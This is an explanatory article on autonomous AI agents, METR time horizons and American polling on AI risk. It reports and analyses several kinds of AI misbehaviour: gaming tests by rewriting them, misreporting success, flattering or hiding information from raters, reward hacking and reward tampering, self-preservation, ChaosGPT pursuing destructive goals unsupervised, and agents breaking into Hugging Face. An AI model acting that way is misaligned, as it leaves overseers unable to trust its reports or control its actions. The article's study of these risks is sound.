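# Autonomous AI agents after ChatGPT: the debate over whether more independent systems are a dangerous path

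## What is an AI agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, with software tools or in the physical world, to reach a goal. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, replies to a message, and a person decides what to do with the reply. An agent can search the web, run programs, edit files, send messages or spend money, and it uses the outcome of each action to choose the next one. The leading AI companies now aim to build agents that could plan and act across almost every task people do.

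Some prominent researchers think this is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the neural networks used in today's systems, fears that people could lose control of very capable agents. Margaret Mitchell, who works on the ethics of AI, objects to handing human decisions to existing systems. Others reject the warnings or think the benefits are worth the risk. Much of the disagreement depends on how agents work and on the meanings of capability, agency and autonomy, terms that people in the debate often use interchangeably.

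### How developers make a language model

Most of today's agents are built around a large language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the reply piece by piece.

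Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* divides training into two stages. The first is pretraining, in which the network learns to imitate what people write. It reads a piece of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Developers repeat this over a large fraction of everything people have ever digitised, and the network ends up with more encyclopedic knowledge than any single person has. It is still a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, since both patterns occur in human writing. Bengio adds that the people who wrote this text were pursuing their own goals, and that the patterns a model picks up carry those goals with them.

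The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio compares this to training animals. Developers use it to teach reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model learns to write out a private "chain of thought" before it answers, because doing so leads to more right answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning to teach models to act, by giving them tools and a job and scoring them on whether they complete it. A third use is what Bengio calls alignment training, which rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that a second AI system predicts they would approve of. No one spells out what that behaviour is, and a model can win approval by flattering raters or hiding information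 from them.

The scores stop when training ends, but the network keeps the numbers they shaped and goes on behaving as if rewards were still coming. Researchers mean this when they call such a system goal-seeking. Bengio writes that models "seek" or "try" as one might write that a plant seeks sunlight, as shorthand for a mechanism that makes behaviour predictable. His argument does not require the model to experience wanting.

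### The loop that turns a model into an agent

The same model can answer questions in one product and run an agent in another. Training for action makes it better at the second job, but the immediate difference lies in the software around it. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the usual arrangement: a model plus a scaffold, which is an ordinary program that gives the model tools and manages the exchange between them. The exchange goes round like this:

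1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning about what to do next.
3. It then writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a command or open a web page.
4. The scaffold recognises the request, carries it out on a real computer and adds the result to the record.
5. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the run hits a limit on time or text.

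The model only produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into actions. A competent programmer can write a simple scaffold in an afternoon, and AutoGPT, an early public agent, used little more than that in the spring of 2023. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) concede that even the non-agentic system they propose as a safer alternative could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, tell it what happened and ask again.

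Planning inside the loop can be explicit or implicit. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. One kind of program searches through a tree of possible moves before it plays, while a trained neural network can propose a good move at once because the foresight is already built into its weights. Language-model agents mix the two, writing out a long plan before some requests and making others without one.

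### One software fault, repaired twice

Suppose that an online shop subtracts a discount twice whenever a customer reloads the payment page. A programmer pastes the complaint into a chatbot, along with the file she suspects. The chatbot replies with a likely cause and corrected code. She finds the code plausible, pastes it into the file and runs the shop's automatic tests. Two fail, so she copies the error messages back into the chat and gets a second version, which passes. She reads the change once more and puts it live. The model may have supplied every idea, but she made every change to the shop herself.

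With an agent, she types one sentence asking for a repair and goes to lunch. These are the decisions that she no longer makes, in the order in which they drop out:

1. *What the model gets to see.* The agent searches the code and opens whatever looks relevant. That may include a settings file with the password to the customer database.
2. *Which explanation to follow up.* The agent settles on one and builds on it.
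3. *Whether to change the file.* In the chat the new code was a suggestion. Now it is an edit.
4. *Whether to run a command.* Tests are programs too, and a badly chosen command can delete data or contact other computers.
5. *What to do about a failure.* When two tests fail, the agent can correct its repair. It can also rewrite the tests so that they pass. Either way the error messages go away.
6. *When the job is finished.* The agent reports success, and its report may be all that she reads.
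7. *Whether customers get the new version.* This goes as well, if she has given the agent permission to publish.

She can keep any of these for herself. A scaffold can pause for approval before each command, or let the agent read everything but publish nothing. Mitchell and co-authors sort systems into five levels of autonomy according to how much of this control the machine has. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but much of that speed is lost if a person has to approve every command.

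### Capability, agency and autonomy

Bengio and colleagues treat agency, the ability to achieve goals by acting, as a matter of degree that depends on three factors. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is how strongly its behaviour tends towards some outcome. Intelligence covers both knowledge and the reasoning that puts it to use. They illustrate how these factors can differ in strength with the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious and may be very intelligent, but is paralysed and cannot act on the world.

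| | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with locked-in syndrome | None | High | High |
| Chess program | Legal moves on a board | High | High, at chess only |
| Script that sells shares when the price drops | Large sums of money | One fixed rule | Almost none |
| Chatbot without tools | Words to a reader | Limited | High |
| Coding agent | Files, commands, often the internet | High during a task | High |

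The chatbot's entry in the first column is easy to underestimate. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system locked inside an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can influence the people who read its output. They also think that confining a system to the internet restricts it little, since human hackers can do a lot there and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

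Capability is how well a system performs the tasks it is given. A model without tools can be extremely capable at mathematics or chemistry and have very little agency. Connecting it to a laboratory's ordering system gives it much more agency without changing the network. Autonomy is how much the system decides and does without a person approving each step. A robot vacuum cleaner has a good deal of autonomy but hardly any capability. The programmer's coding agent has the same capability and tools whether or not she approves each command, but it has more autonomy when she doesn't.

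The literature does not always separate capability, affordances and autonomy. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe a more agentic system as one with greater ability to achieve its goals "autonomously", which combines capability with autonomy. The distinction matters because different people control each one. Developers raise capability in training, whoever connects the tools sets the affordances, and the customer often sets the autonomy by ticking a box. An objection to training ever more capable models is therefore different from an objection to letting today's models work unsupervised, and a good answer to one may not answer the other. In practice, though, the three affect each other. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless commands in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, so a more capable agent is likely to end up with more autonomy without anyone having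 argued for it.

### How far agents have come by late 2026

The best-known yardstick is METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes over it, that a model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The evaluators assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. They pay professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent then gets six runs at each task. To its record of successes and failures METR fits a curve of the form

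p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. This is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length and failed every time on another third.

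In March 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months (METR, 2026). The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours roughly fits the faster rate, since it amounts to five doublings in twenty months, or one every four months, although the tasks changed in between.

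*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later published version of METR's first paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reliability and adapting to mistakes would matter so much because an agent works in a loop of many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from an error finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

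A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. People often misread it as how long the agent can work alone, but the agent usually needs far less time than the person. The horizon measures what an agent can do with tools, not how much autonomy people give it. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a job in which failure has serious consequences.

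A larger gap comes from the kind of work the tasks represent, which is self-contained and well specified. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is much less than someone who knows the project would get done. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth in horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

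Training accounts for much of this unevenness. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so provide a clear score for reinforcement learning. Tasks that require judgment lack such a score, and the November update included some of them. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

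The figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, mostly because the old task set contained so few long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any single horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a subtler problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take thirty, while beyond thirty minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than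 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models since March 2025 have been advancing through the harder range, which is evidence against the idea that recent growth came from an easy part of the scale.

The most damaging comparison uses data from inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were fixed, it would not much reassure people worried about agents, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. More importantly, Naam found that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and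 October 2026 than the chart would predict. That is only four months of data from one company, but if the trend holds, the doubling time for checkable tasks is a poor guide to how fast agents are improving at ordinary work.

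## How did concern spread after ChatGPT, among researchers and the public?

ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users two months later, Mannie (2023) reported for Canada's Global News. By the summer of 2023, some of the scientists whose work had made it possible were warning that AI could wipe out humanity. The American public also grew more concerned over those months. Several of the researchers have explained in detail what changed their minds, but it is less clear why the public's views changed, or how much of its concern relates to agents.

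### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio had known the argument about losing control of AI for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, he recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Bengio followed the reasoning but carried on as before. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, so people would enjoy the benefits of weaker systems long before any danger arrived. He also expected it to work quite differently from the systems in his laboratory, so it was hard to see how to design safety measures in advance. He did support rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

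When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. It had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was better at the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call "system 2". Bengio had spent years trying to build this kind of thinking into neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had made GPT-4 better by using more computing power and more or better data, without fundamentally changing the design.

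That undid the main assumption behind Bengio's old view. If computing power could close much of the gap, human-level AI did not have to wait for a scientific breakthrough, and he had been working for over two years on a method that might close the rest. He cut his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence. He told Time magazine that his first reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral", and it took him all winter and much of the spring to come to terms with what he now believed.

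Yoshua Bengio's public warnings in 2023 were as much about misuse as about loss of control. In May he said that the big technology companies' race threatened "the very nature of truth", a phrase Bove (2023) used in the headline of *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech’s arms race threatens*. In a radio interview for WNYC Studios, he said the short-term risk was disruption of democracies, and that loss of control was a risk for the coming years. His essay connects the two risks. A few instructions or a little extra training could turn a harmless-looking model to malicious ends for almost no money, and a chatbot could be turned into an agent that acts on the internet just as cheaply. After he started reading AI safety research, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make such an agent controllable.

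Bengio thinks that emotion as well as evidence changed his mind. In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin reminded him that in 2019 he had reportedly called fears of this kind "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had probably meant the *Terminator* films, with their time travel, but he admitted that he had hidden behind the belief that any danger was far off, because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He said that love for his children overcame this. Wiblin was wary of this sort of explanation, because people who dismiss the risk say that those who worry have read too much science fiction, an argument he finds frustrating and unpersuasive. He is right that people's motives cannot settle who is correct. Bengio's argument from the speed of progress does not depend on his motives, and other experts saw the same progress without alarm, including Yann LeCun,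 who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

### The pause letter

The first large public appeal came on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 was released. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop by themselves. Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. Bengio told WNYC Studios that they were asking for a halt to work on the most powerful systems,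 not to AI research in general.

No major laboratory paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. People worried about AI were divided from the first months of the public debate, and some of them were among the letter's sharpest critics. Mitchell had co-written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited in its support. She and her co-authors Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to force companies to be open about their systems and accountable for them.

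The letter based its limit on the capability of models in training and did not cover what people might connect to existing models. Someone demonstrated this gap almost immediately.

### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

At the end of March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT, a free program that let GPT-4 search the web and write files to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. AutoGPT used an existing model, so a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 would not have affected it. Within weeks it was among the most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It was much better at drawing up plans than at carrying them out. Users found that it often repeated the same step, or lost track of what it was doing and ran up a bill for the use of GPT-4.

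By default, AutoGPT asked for approval before each action, but a "continuous mode" removed this check. In early April, an anonymous user turned that mode on and gave a copy of the program, named ChaosGPT, goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It looked up the most destructive weapons and made a note about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It then tried to enlist a second language model, which refused to help, and posted messages about its plans on Twitter, but got no further.

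ChaosGPT is weak evidence of danger. It did no damage, and it had not drifted from its instructions, since a person chose its goal. But it does show how easily a chatbot could be turned into an agent that pursued a terrible goal without supervision. This took only a free program, an OpenAI account and one changed setting, and someone did it within about a week, apparently for entertainment. The agent was harmless only because the model wasn't capable enough, and companies were working to make models more capable. Bengio, whose essay mentions AutoGPT but not ChaosGPT, concluded that more powerful models could make catastrophe possible within a few years, through carelessness, malice or loss of control of highly autonomous systems.

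### Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75 and had worked for Google for a decade, had not signed the pause letter. He did not want to criticise AI companies in public while he worked for one. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had resigned. Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. He told the newspaper that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

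Hinton had also come to suspect that digital networks learn in a way that brains cannot match, a point that Bengio's essay credits to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that month. Every copy of a digital network can have the same parameters. A company can therefore train a thousand copies on different data, combine their adjustments and send the result back to all of them, so that every copy learns from what the others read. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to put what they know into words. Bengio gives the speed of spoken language as 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on a network with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take about 1,300 years, while a data centre can copy it in minutes or less. Hinton concluded that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would not stay at the human level for long. This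 argument is about capability and does not by itself explain why such a machine would act against people.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three companies whose work the pause letter would have interrupted. Signing was easy for them because the statement contained no deadline or rule and did not mention agents, so they could agree with it and keep training larger models. Before 2023 politicians and journalists could treat the fear of extinction from AI as eccentric, but this became much harder once the executives building the technology had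 endorsed it.

### American opinion since 2021

The most useful figures on public opinion come from the Pew Research Center, which began asking about AI a year before ChatGPT was released. It asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results for the whole series, up to a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026.

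| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

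Nearly all the change came between the second survey and the third. Pew sampled more than 10,000 people in each of those years, so the 14-point rise is far too large to be chance. A change of wording does not explain it either. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that in 2021 Pew gave people a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", a phrase it later dropped. But the figures before and after the jump both come from the later wording, and the result changed by only one point when Pew switched.

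Pew carried out its 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT was already available when 38% said they were more concerned than excited about AI. The jump in concern came over the following seven and a half months, which also brought GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and a strike by Hollywood writers who wanted limits on the use of AI. Most of this would not have happened, or not so soon, without ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having caused the jump, but national averages cannot separate the effect of the product from that of the publicity, because there was no comparable group of Americans who missed it all.

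Some evidence suggests that the publicity raised concern more than people's own experience of the chatbot did. In March 2023 Pew found that 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 14% had tried it. Concern rose at least as much among people over 50 (16 points) as among adults under 30 (13 points), who were the most likely to have used it. If trying ChatGPT had been the main cause, one would expect concern to have risen more among the younger group.

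Pew's question is about AI in daily life, including face recognition, automated customer service and video recommendations. A parent who worries about homework gives the same answer as someone who expects machines to take over. The answers since 2023 have had little to do with agents. In three years, agents went from the unreliable AutoGPT to completing tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but the national figure never moved by more than two points.

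The steady average hides large differences by age. Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 13 points since 2023, while among people aged 50 to 64 it has fallen by 12. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) confirms the trend among the young with a different question, whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who answered "more harm" rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in May 2026. Among all adults, Gallup's figures follow a different pattern from Pew's, with "more harm" falling from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rising to 39% in 2026. People can apparently stay uneasy about a technology while changing their minds about whether it does harm. Gallup's series starts in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how ChatGPT affected opinion.

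### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about more extreme risks in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

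Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is a reasonable reading, but the risk they have in mind may be small. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may well be "somewhat concerned", and the words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. A poll for the news site *Politico* came closer to asking for a probability. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two-thirds of just over 2,000 adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. This question was still about what AI could do, and "terrified" is the headline writer's word. A moderate chance of extinction would be an enormous risk if people meant it literally, but they may well not, because very few of them have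 changed how they live or vote because of it.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about the speed of AI development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that almost as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said so about promoting innovation. Respondents can easily call every goal important, so the order of these priorities means more than the percentages.

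CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) comes closest to the subject of agents. Most Americans polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

### Fear of agents, and other fears

Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. It was the only question in this group that compared the two directly. Humans using AI were the greater concern for 52%, and agents for 33%. The 73% therefore doesn't measure fear of agents alone, because the question about survival did not specify how the threat would arise. Someone thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or of war between AI-armed states, would also have said yes. The 33% is still remarkable for a danger that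 hardly anyone outside a small field discussed before 2023, and people who put misuse first may be afraid of agents too.

Bengio's ranking of the risks has moved in the same direction as the public's. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that he now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize lasting power than people are to lose control of AI by accident. Few poll respondents would give his reason, which is that he believes he has found a technical way to prevent such a loss of control.

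Far more people expect AI to eliminate jobs than rank agents as the main danger. In Pew's June survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% thought it would lead to more. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next 10 years. The difference between the two surveys probably comes from the answer options, since 14% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Pew's longer period should not lower its figure, because jobs lost by 2036 would usually still be missing in 2046. The fear for jobs is older than capable agents, as Gallup's figure was already 75% in 2023.

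Fear for jobs and fear of agents overlap, because a system has to be able to do a job by itself before an employer can use it to replace someone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, has both fears. He imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, and he also brings up the *Terminator* films. But his number one concern is the loss of jobs, including his own, and a truck that drove perfectly and obeyed every instruction would still put him out of work. Better control over agents would not protect his job and might even speed up his replacement, since an employer is more likely to buy a reliable truck.

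Distrust of the companies is also widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, and among adults under 30 the figure fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Yet in the *Politico* poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt. Many Americans evidently believe the warnings without trusting the people who give them. An executive who says a product may be catastrophic but keeps building it gives listeners a reason to do both.

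Among the ordinary harms listed in a Fox News poll in April 2026, voters were most concerned about privacy (Balara 2026). The poll found that 63% thought AI hurts privacy and 56% thought it hurts job creation. Only 38% said it hurts people's daily lives, and 30% said it hurts their own. People seem to expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. Frequent users are nearly as worried as everyone else. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found in August that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. The share who said AI made them angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

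### How wording and news move the answers

How lopsided opinion on AI looks depends most on whether a survey offers a middle option. Pew and Gallup both offer one, and in both surveys only 9% of people gave a positive answer. In Quinnipiac's poll of March 2026, people had to choose whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said more good and 55% more harm. The ratio of negative to positive answers is nearly six to one in Pew's survey and well under two to one in Quinnipiac's. Roser compared five such surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. That finding is reliable, but the size of the ratio mostly reflects how the question was designed.

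Support for a pause or a more cautious approach also varies with the question, from 30% to 80%. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that just under two-thirds supported holding back advanced AI until it is proven safe. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters chose a careful approach when Fox News offered only that or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac's poll is probably the fairest guide to support for a halt, because it let people choose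 something milder, and its result agrees with the conclusion that CBS drew.

Many people who want AI development to slow down do not object in principle to building it. In a July 2026 survey by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

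Public opinion moved little despite the summer's news. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "more harm than good" about AI in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September, though the Hugging Face attack happened between the two. YouGov found 71% saying AI was moving "too fast" in the first half of May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 65% at the turn of June (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC's 64% in late September is close to the June figure. YouGov's six-point drop within a month has no obvious cause, which is a reason not to read much into any single result.

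Answers to questions about serious risks may change more quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, in the weeks after Hinton's resignation, 61% of Americans already agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future. The 73% and two-thirds found in September 2026 suggest a modest increase at most, and the wording differed each time.

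Party affiliation may be starting to matter more. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. By then President Trump had come out against a slowdown, and his supporters may have followed him. But the two organisations use different panels, so part of the change could come from the method. YouGov questions people who have signed up to answer surveys online, and Roser excluded all such polls from his comparison because they can be badly biased. His example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

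### Other countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed. Italy matched the American figure, and South Korea had the lowest, at 16%. A median of only 16% were more excited than concerned, and the most common answer was an equal mixture of both.

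The market research company Ipsos found a wider spread in 2024, when it asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed and in Indonesia 80%, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos runs these surveys online, and in countries such as China and Indonesia its respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population, which probably inflates the figures. Both studies also predate the events of 2026 and concern AI in general. They show that exposure to AI does not automatically lead to worry about it, since South Korea is one of the most heavily digitised societies.

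## Why might an agent act against the people who built it?

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent could act against its developers without malice. In their account, developers cannot reliably give an agent the goal they have in mind. Whatever goal it ends up with, staying switched on and gaining resources will usually help, and people may stand in the way. A weak agent would have to put up with them, but a much more capable one might not.

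Agents have since misbehaved in ways that resemble parts of this story. But the argument is about systems far more capable than today's, so it has to rest in large part on reasoning, and philosophers have disputed several of its steps.

### How an agent could end up with the wrong goal

An agent might act against its developers because the objective they train it for does not capture what they want. Bengio and colleagues explain this problem, called goal misspecification, with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. An agent with the goal of reducing deadly disease, for example, could bring the number of cases to zero by killing everything that can fall ill. Developers could forbid that, but there are far too many other unacceptable methods to list. Legislators have the same trouble with companies that obey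 the letter of a tax law but defeat its purpose. When an AI system exploits a gap like this in its scoring, researchers call it reward hacking.

Today's language models are trained on so much human writing that they usually interpret a request as a person would, not literally as in the Midas story. Few would treat "reduce disease" as permission to kill. The difficulty now lies in the scores that developers use in training. A coding agent scored on whether a program's tests pass earns the same reward for rewriting the tests as for repairing the fault.

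An agent that scores perfectly in training may still have learned the wrong goal. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. The coin was usually at the end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. Both goals had earned nearly the same rewards in training, so the training did little to favour the right one. Learning a goal that fits the training but differs from the intended one is called goal misgeneralisation. It worries people more than an ordinary breakdown because the agent still acts competently. Moving the coin around during training would probably have fixed the problem, but developers can only do that for ambiguities they have thought of.

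A language model may also pick up goals during pretraining, before it receives any reward, from the people whose writing it learns to continue. The context determines what sort of person it imitates. Bengio and colleagues point out that this person need not be benevolent, and that developers cannot foresee every context. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) calls it a plausible hypothesis that some of the self-preserving behaviour seen in experiments comes from this imitation, since people generally want to stay alive and their writing reflects it. But human writing is also full of duty and self-sacrifice, so imitation could just as well produce an agent that accepts being switched off. If models do imitate people this way, developers don't know which kind of agent they will get in a situation they never tested.

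### Tampering with the reward

In reward tampering, an agent takes control of the mechanism that rewards it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear with fish. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it can simply take the fish. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can't reach the reward mechanism. But an AI agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a capable agent with access to that computer could change it.

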